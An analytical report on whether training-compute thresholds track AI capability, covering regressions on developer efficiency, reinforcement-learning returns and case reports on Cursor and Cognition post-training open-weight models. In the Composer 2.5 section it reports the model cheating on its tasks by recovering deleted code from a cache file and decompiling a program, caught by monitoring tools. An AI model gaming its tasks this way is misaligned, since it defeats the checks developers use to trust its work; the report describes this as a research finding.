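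Even if the study is right about the past, additional compute may bring smaller gains in future. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes a working paper in which Thompson and his co-authors argue that the returns to raw compute will shrink and that models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, think a company is unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without superior access to compute. The two views are compatible if the leaders need more and more compute to maintain a shrinking lead.

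### What the developer effects measure

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest developer effects. Each gets about 61 times as much out of its compute as the small developers do, while DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3. The coefficients imply factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but these estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to more than 500, so the data cannot show whether OpenAI has any special technique. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. Errors in the compute figures add to the uncertainty, because overstating a company's compute tenfold understates its efficiency tenfold.

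It is also unclear whether the large effects come from private techniques. Nvidia made its small Minitron 4B model by cutting parts out of a larger model and retraining what remained, and the study's compute figure covers only the retraining. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had generated. In both cases, some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute used on another model. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the things a developer effect can include, along with data, fine-tuning and good engineering. The regression cannot separate private RL tasks from these other factors, so even a large and precise developer effect would not confirm premise 2.

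Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. After removing the effects of developer and period, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th, enough to raise a score from 50 to about 78 per cent. If a company's advantage came from methods it could apply at will, its models should be more alike. However, the regression gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period, so it would attribute part of the effect of a technique discovered in 2024 to the company's later models individually rather than to the company.

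Private technique looks somewhat more important in mathematics. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the compute share of the top model's score fell from 75 to 73 per cent. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and the spread between models of the same developer was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have focused on mathematics.

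Efficiency gains have their clearest effect below the frontier. Among the major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Models that match a past frontier will therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold, though how soon is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. At those rates, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need between 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now.

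The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured is roughly 3.5-fold a year, near the bottom of that range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the top figure, 60-fold, from a weighted average across capability levels, but the median gives 16-fold. The paper measures how fast later models match an earlier score by any means, including private techniques, so it should give a higher number than a measure of shared progress alone. Its forecast for the following year has an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, too wide for a regulator to use in deciding how often to revise a threshold.

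### What a given pretraining budget can reach

MMLU-Pro is a poor test of premise 1, because post-training does little to improve scores on it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared purely pretrained models with post-trained ones on six tests. On MMLU-Pro, the pretrained models scored close to the best that any model had reached with the same pretraining compute. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, a test of following instructions, they scored far below the best. A study that uses MMLU-Pro will therefore tend to find that pretraining matters most, whether or not that is true of other abilities. MMLU-Pro is also a question-answering test, while many RL environments train models to act over many steps.

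Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what score a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget, using the post-training methods of the time. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own. For each test they estimated a ceiling that 98 per cent of models should fall below:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is how far it can rise above that level, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. The researchers avoided using the single best score because outliers would distort it. One derivative of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 per cent on MATH Level 5, while the next best derivative of the same model scored 8 per cent.

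At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated ceiling is 83 per cent on IFEval, 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such ceilings last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro and the science questions of GPQA, the share of new models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On MATH Level 5, newer models repeatedly exceeded the ceiling.

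Results by model size are similar. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5. Better post-training could be one reason, but developers also now train small models on far more text. In the newest models, the MATH ceiling rose mainly at high levels of pretraining compute, which suggests that models trained with little compute did not benefit much.

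A threshold based on pretraining compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model might know, but a weak guide to how well it does mathematics. Among frontier models, including closed ones, Zhang and colleagues found a clear relationship between compute and scores on GPQA Diamond, but none between compute and scores on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. The lack of a trend in mathematics may be partly because the best models have little left to gain on those tests.

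Premise 3 is harder to judge from these data. Most of the models are public derivatives of open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen, so the ceilings show what public post-training can do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of training recipe could raise the ceilings. Private environments might be such a recipe, but their effect would not appear in the data until someone used them on an open-weight model and published the result.

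### After reinforcement learning grew

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use when answering. When they included the models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, just as RL was becoming a larger part of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to *Predictable GRPO* (2026). The same paper notes that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

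GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, did not fit the pattern in the regression. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite a smaller training run. New reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

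Broader measurements also fit premise 1. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. As with o1, some of that difference comes from the models using more compute to produce each answer.

But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It thinks OpenAI held back from a larger post-training run because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps the post-training data. Developing a private technique may therefore itself require compute. Some techniques also work only with a lot of compute, and Epoch AI found that the most effective of DeepSeek's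 innovations work best at scale. A regression with separate terms for compute and technique will misattribute gains like these. Money and talented staff cause the same problem because they tend to go where the compute is.

The obvious remedy would be to repeat the regression with RL compute included, but developers seldom publish it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, instead trained their own models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to play chess. They pretrained them on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. The share of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt followed

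R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where L is the model's prediction error after pretraining, N its number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the performance at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Lower prediction error went with higher scores after RL, and models with more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The results had the same pattern when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

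Pretraining and RL are complements in this experiment, so a follower with a weak base model gets less from the same RL. The ideal RL share of the budget also rose as the budget grew, and the fitted law puts it at about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million. At 28 per cent, total compute is 1.4 times pretraining compute, so a rule that counted pretraining alone would still rank models in nearly the right order. It is unknown whether this holds for frontier models, because the calculation covers budgets only up to 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold. All the models also trained on puzzles from the same collection, so the experiment cannot show what a developer would gain from better private tasks.

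Longer forecasts of the returns to RL are not reliable yet. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to the relationship between RL compute and scores. One flattens towards a ceiling, and the other adds the same amount to the score for each tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. In mathematics they also predicted scores well for up to twice as much compute, but predictions for coding and planning were less dependable. RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, well outside the range where anyone has shown that these curves work.

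## Controlled comparisons: the same base model with more post-training

A regression over hundreds of models cannot fully separate the effect of post-training from other differences between developers. A more direct method is to test one base model before and after further training. Both versions have the same pretraining data, pretraining compute and number of parameters, so these cannot explain a change in the score. The change could still come from the extra training or from anything else that changed at the same time. Reasoning models, for example, nearly always write much longer answers after the training.

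### Two early comparisons

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented early case. DeepSeek made it by training V3-Base, the pretrained version of its V3 model, with RL alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Programs graded the attempts by checking final answers or running test cases on code. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

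Early accounts overstated how much compute this took. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated the RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of pretraining, and Epoch AI later repeated that share alongside a rise from 10 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size, so the estimate assumed batches of 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, which turned out to be 128 times too large. DeepSeek now reports that the RL took 101,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, just under 4 per cent of the 2.66 million hours used for pretraining.

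In FLOP, the share is probably smaller still. The run produced about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, then 8N operations per token give

8 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10,000 × (5.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

or about 0.5 per cent of pretraining. This leaves out some of the cost of handling long texts, but even a figure several times higher would barely change the model's total. R1-Zero would have been in the same position under a rule that counted RL as under one that ignored it.

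The 62-point gain came partly from more computation per answer, not just from the change in weights. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, answer length and score both jumped.

DeepSeek's finished R1 model, which went through several rounds of fine-tuning and RL, allows a broader comparison. R1 and the ordinary V3 chat model both started from V3-Base, so they differ only in post-training.

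| Test | What it measures | V3, per cent | R1, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 |
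| IFEval | Following instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The differences probably understate how much reasoning training can improve a model, because V3 had already been trained partly on the outputs of an earlier R1 model, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out.

Two rows matter for premise 2, and they support different conclusions. R1 gained only 7 points at fixing real software, and DeepSeek says it had very little RL data for that kind of work. This fits the idea that the supply of good tasks limits what a developer can achieve. In mathematics R1 gained 41 points, but DeepSeek took all its mathematics questions for RL from competitions held before 2023, so a rival could have collected much the same material.

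The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is less certain, because the shared base model is only an inference. If o1 had a stronger base, the extra training explains less of the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond and of the rise from 50 to 95 per cent that Epoch AI reports on MATH Level 5. But using the same compute for more pretraining would have raised scores much less. Mertens and colleagues estimated how MMLU-Pro scores rise with compute, and on their estimate, 10 per cent more compute, which is probably more than the extra training used, raises a score of 50 per cent by less than one point.

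### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 29 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 45 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common unit for techniques applied after pretraining, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the technique. The calculation has four steps:

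1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Epoch AI illustrates why GPT-5 needed less training than GPT-4.5 with an example in which pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The compute-equivalent gain is 200/20 = 10, and the total training cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

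The same arithmetic shows how a compute rule could miss a capable model. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth as much for reasoning training. A regulator who counts both gets 2.2 × 10²⁴, well under the European threshold of 10²⁵. If reasoning training gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model performs like one pretrained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no reasoning training, which is twice the threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this if every developer could use the technique, because the largest training runs would still produce the best models. The ranking of models by compute would stop matching their ranking by capability only if some developers couldn't use the technique, and a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure whether they can.

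Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques they examined had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, though some of these techniques involved prompting a model rather than training it. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

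These gains are often narrow, and when they are, no single number can describe them. The training behind OpenAI's InstructGPT was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions but brought no gain on many other language tests.

For reasoning models, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating compute to scores in OpenAI's GPT family. It used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models were essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI could compare such pairs, and only slightly better on tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

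Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on pretraining let the company match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If that is right, a company's private knowledge of pretraining can help about as much as the invention of reasoning training did. Premise 1 does not account for this.

### Better weights or longer reasoning

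RL can improve a model's answers without making them longer. It can also teach the model to make good use of much longer answers, which cost more each time the model runs. To separate these effects, researchers have to compare the model before and after RL at the same number of tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking because users can turn its extended thinking on or off and limit its length. Using those settings, Epoch AI attributed about half of the compute-equivalent gain to training and half to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain attributed to training also came from longer outputs.

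The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for answer length using the same data. He drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it Claude 3.5 fell. Claude 3.7 gained 34 points on MATH Level 5, of which only 6 came from better answers at the same length and 28 from answers up to 30 times as long. The same-length gain was 9 of 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 4 of 49 on a mock AIME.

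Ord's calculation assumes, as Epoch AI's does, that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added. The 28 points also depend on the training, not only on the extra tokens, because Claude 3.5 might have gained little from writing 30 times as much. Anyone who downloads a reasoning model's weights gets both the better short answers and the ability to use long ones, but a training-compute rule does not count the computation that users later spend on the long answers.

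RL can also make answers shorter. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model at first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then pushed it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its answers lengthened again and its scores rose further. Longer reasoning alone is hard to square with the phase in which the model solved problems with fewer tokens.

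### Returns as reinforcement learning grows

R1-Zero and o1 used small amounts of RL, and a method can give large returns at first and poor ones later. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the returns change. Most of their runs trained the same model, with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They described each run with

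R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model's success rate starts at 30 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, and B is 1. At C_mid, the model succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Ten times as much compute raises this to about 57 per cent, and another tenfold increase adds less than 3 points. A developer who extrapolated from the first gain would badly overestimate the second.

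The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues call the best combination of methods ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run closely matched the results over the next 50,000.

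Khatri and colleagues used the same set of about 53,000 problems in all these comparisons, so the higher ceiling came from better methods, which they published, rather than from better tasks. The base model also mattered a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that the returns to reinforcement learning (RL) at the frontier are poor. The argument starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent. In the other, 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because RL gave about half as many points for each tenfold increase in compute, Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times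 as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

The figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL, a 60-point gain would take about 4,000 times as much RL. In a later OpenAI graph covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,000 times as much for the same gain. By either estimate, the gain is still very small relative to the added RL.

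Developers could ignore this while RL was cheap. If RL rises from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, total training compute goes up by only about 9 per cent. But xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

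and each further one multiplies it by nearly 10. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before RL became too expensive to expand in this way.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. The figure depends on slopes read from a few points on graphs whose details OpenAI did not publish. Training methods have also improved since. ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as the one for DeepSeek's older method, although Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, so the gain from RL on those tasks cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference.

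Inference also gets cheaper. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about three. The two models have different base models, so better pretraining may explain some of the drop.

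The dispute bears directly on premise 2. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks and environments probably account for much of the progress since o3, though it has not measured this. If it is correct, a developer with better environments gets more from each FLOP of RL, and a count of FLOP will understate how capable that developer's models are. If Ord is correct, developers who want much more from RL will have to use so much compute that the increase would show up under any rule that counts all training compute.

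### Adding ability or drawing it out

RL might teach a model to do things its base could not, or it might make the model do reliably what the base already did occasionally. In the second case, pretraining compute would be a much better guide to how capable a model could become.

The usual test gives each model many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

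1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 1 per cent of the time. After RL, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1 to 50 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model still solves only one.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews evidence for both views. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL-trained models did much better than base models when given few attempts, but the base models often caught up when given many. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues taught models separate functions f and g without showing them the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

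*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds both patterns using two fixed base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. In most cases, especially in mathematics, RL raised the score with one attempt but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL raised both scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

The same paper compares the strategies that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that RL narrowed the model's approach. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5 per cent of its answers has about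 a 44 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 16.

Tests that allow many attempts have the opposite weakness, because a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts. Without that check, a high score with 1,024 attempts is poor evidence that a base model could already do the mathematics.

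Shen and colleagues studied RL in chess, where researchers can check every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it reinforced some wrong ones too. For their larger models, RL hardly improved success within 16 attempts, and using the same compute for more pretraining could raise it more. Meta reports that RL at a much larger scale steadily raised Muse Spark's success rate with both one attempt and 16. But Meta measured this on the tasks used in training, and 16 attempts are too few to show what the base model could do with a thousand.

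Qu argues that the effect of RL depends on the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, RL makes them more common. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, RL may teach it to combine them, provided that some attempt succeeds during training. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could reliably perform every component skill but learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills was enough to make RL work.

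Private data could therefore matter before RL begins. A rival that obtained a leader's hardest tasks might get no benefit from them if it lacked the training that prepared the leader's models for those tasks.

Even RL that only makes existing skills more reliable can matter a lot on long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a model must get 100 independent steps right, raising its reliability from 90 to 99 per cent per step increases its success rate from about one in 38,000 attempts to more than one in three. The model can now do a job it almost never finished before, without having learned a new skill for any step. For a regulator concerned with what a model can do in use, this is a gain in capability, so premise 1 does not require RL to create new skills.

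Premise 3 depends more on how the dispute is resolved. If the base model already contains most of the ability, a company that downloads a strong open-weight model needs only adequate tasks to draw that ability out, and the leaders' private collections give them less of an advantage.

### Changing the tasks and holding the rest fixed

A large gain from post-training doesn't show that private tasks caused it. The best test of premise 2 would use the same base model and the same amount of RL compute, and change only the tasks.

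*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* comes close to a controlled comparison with its Qwen model. One version trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both ran for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. The added problems improved coding but not every other kind of task. On one set of programming contests, with 1,024 attempts, one version scored above the base model and the other below it. When both runs continued to 350 steps, the mathematics-only version kept improving at about the predicted rate, while the mixed version began to level off.

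So the choice of tasks can change which abilities improve and how long the improvement lasts, even when the added tasks make up less than a tenth of the collection. But more variety did not make the model better at everything, and this experiment can't show whether it would with thousands of different environments instead of two subjects.

The quality of the grader matters too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a way to train research agents (models that search for sources and write reports) using a detailed marking scheme built from the evidence for each question. The method reached competitive results in 140 training steps, against 1,900 for an earlier open system called DR Tulu, and used about one-thirteenth as many GPU-hours of RL. The total cost was about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000. Different chips and search delays explain some of the saving in hours, but the number of attempts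 also fell by a factor of 6.8.

If that result carries over to other kinds of work, a developer with better graders could get the same model from a small fraction of the RL compute. This supports premise 2's claim that the material matters. It gives less support to the claim that the material must be private, since researchers described the method openly and ran it on a tiny budget. After about one pass through the original 9,000 examples, further training on them brought no benefit and sometimes made the model worse.

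Better grading may use a lot of compute, for example when a language model scores every step of an attempt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore counts compute for grading, search and learning together and holds the total roughly fixed. An experiment that leaves out the grader's compute can make the grader look more efficient than it is.

None of these experiments compares a frontier developer's private environments with public ones on the same base model. Such a comparison would require access to the private environments, and their owner would have little commercial reason to publish the result. Somewhat closer evidence comes from companies outside the frontier laboratories that have trained open-weight models on their own private tasks.

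## Case reports: companies that trained open-weight models on private tasks

Cursor and Cognition, which sell AI coding tools, and Bridgewater, a hedge fund, each trained a Chinese open-weight model on tasks that outsiders can't access. Each reported scores close to or above those of closed frontier models. These results are relevant to premise 3, that rivals who start from open weights cannot match the leaders' private material.

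The companies wrote all three accounts themselves. A company whose model turned out mediocre would have had little reason to publish, so the cases show what a follower can achieve but not how often followers succeed. All three companies also had good private material, and a rival without it might do much worse.

### Cursor: practice in a copy of the product

Cursor is a platform on which programmers hand work to AI agents, and Composer is the company's own model for that work. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the team chose a base model from three open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The team tested what each model knew about programming, how well it kept track of many edits to a file, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. It ignored scores on tests of coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change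 those abilities drastically. The team chose Kimi K2.5 because it knew the most about programming, scoring 83 per cent against DeepSeek's 69, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two tests.

Training began with additional pretraining on mostly code. To test whether this step helped, the researchers gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining, then trained all three with the same RL. The better a copy was at predicting code after this pretraining, the higher its rewards in RL, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding in chess that pretraining and RL are complements.

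Cursor built a copy of its product for the RL. The model trained in virtual machines with the same tools it would later use for customers, and Cursor ran a second set of its servers so that functions such as code search behaved as they do in the product. Cursor rewarded correct and concise code, good style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It needed many tasks because the model never trained on the same one twice.

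A competitor would find this environment hard to copy but would have limited use for it, because it teaches a model to work with Cursor's tools. In Teece's terms, the environment and the product are co-specialised.

During RL, the model's average score rose, and so did its best score over several attempts at each task. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. In mathematics, by contrast, RL has often lowered a model's best score over a very large number of attempts.

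Cursor measured the result mainly on CursorBench, a private test built from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. The company considers public tests a poor guide, partly because their tasks are small and precisely described and their solutions leak into training data. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, and its description is much shorter.

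The scores in the table are percentages. Each model's developer reported the figures in parentheses. The others come from Cursor's own set-up, except the 58.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cursor took from a public leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 (base) | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 75.8 (77.8) | 76.8 |
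| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 58.0 (65.4) | 66.5 (75.1) |

Cursor's extra training raised the model's score on CursorBench by 25 points, putting it above Opus 4.6 and within 3 points of GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored less than one point above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 8 points lower in Cursor's set-up than in Moonshot's, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools. GLM-5's results also suggest this. Without any of Cursor's training, it came within about 2 points of Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench, another public test, but was 19 points behind on CursorBench.

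GPT-5.4's lead on Terminal-Bench also depends on who ran the test. It is 5 points in Cursor's set-up and 13 by OpenAI's own figure. Part of the difference comes from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked five tasks that Cursor then scored as failures.

Cursor trained its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to solve most of its practice problems during RL, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent first deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must then rebuild it so that the program's tests pass.

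Cursor's model sometimes cheated on its tasks. In one case it recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor caught these cases with AI monitoring tools. A follower that generates tasks on this scale therefore also needs the skill to detect and prevent cheating, which it can't get by downloading the weights.

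Composer 2.5 was not a cheap adaptation. Cursor reportedly used about 85 per cent of the model's total compute after the base, which would make its own training 0.85/0.15, or nearly 6 times, as large as Moonshot's. If Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute as the original Kimi K2, which has the same number of active parameters, the total is

(3.0 × 10²⁴) / 0.15 = 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and Cursor's part is 1.7 × 10²⁵. This assumes that the reported share refers to FLOP and not to chip time or money, and whether the total crosses a legal threshold depends on what the law counts. But it is clearly a different kind of project from Thomson Reuters' inexpensive final run. A regulator who counted only each company's own training would miss Thomson Reuters and could easily catch Cursor.

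### Cognition: a better base and a smaller gain

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built two recent models on top of Moonshot's models. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which started from Kimi K2.7. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes its successor, which started from Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had already trained both base models extensively with RL, so the results show what further RL by a second company can add.

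Pan and colleagues ran every practice task through automated checks, removed tasks that taught the model little and changed others to make cheating harder. They also trained the model to summarise its progress and continue from the summary, so it could work on jobs too long to fit in its memory. For SWE-2, Cognition tripled the number of RL environments and used earlier checkpoints of the model to help make the graders harder to fool.

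The table compares each model's results, in per cent, with those of its base model and of closed models of the time. The closed models are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for SWE-1.7, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra for SWE-2.

| Model and test | Base | After Cognition's training | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, FrontierCode | 30.1 | 42.3 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| SWE-1.7, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
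| SWE-1.7, SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.8 |
| SWE-2, FrontierCode | 44.2 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| SWE-2, DeepSWE | 68.5 | 73.0 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| SWE-2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| SWE-2, Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

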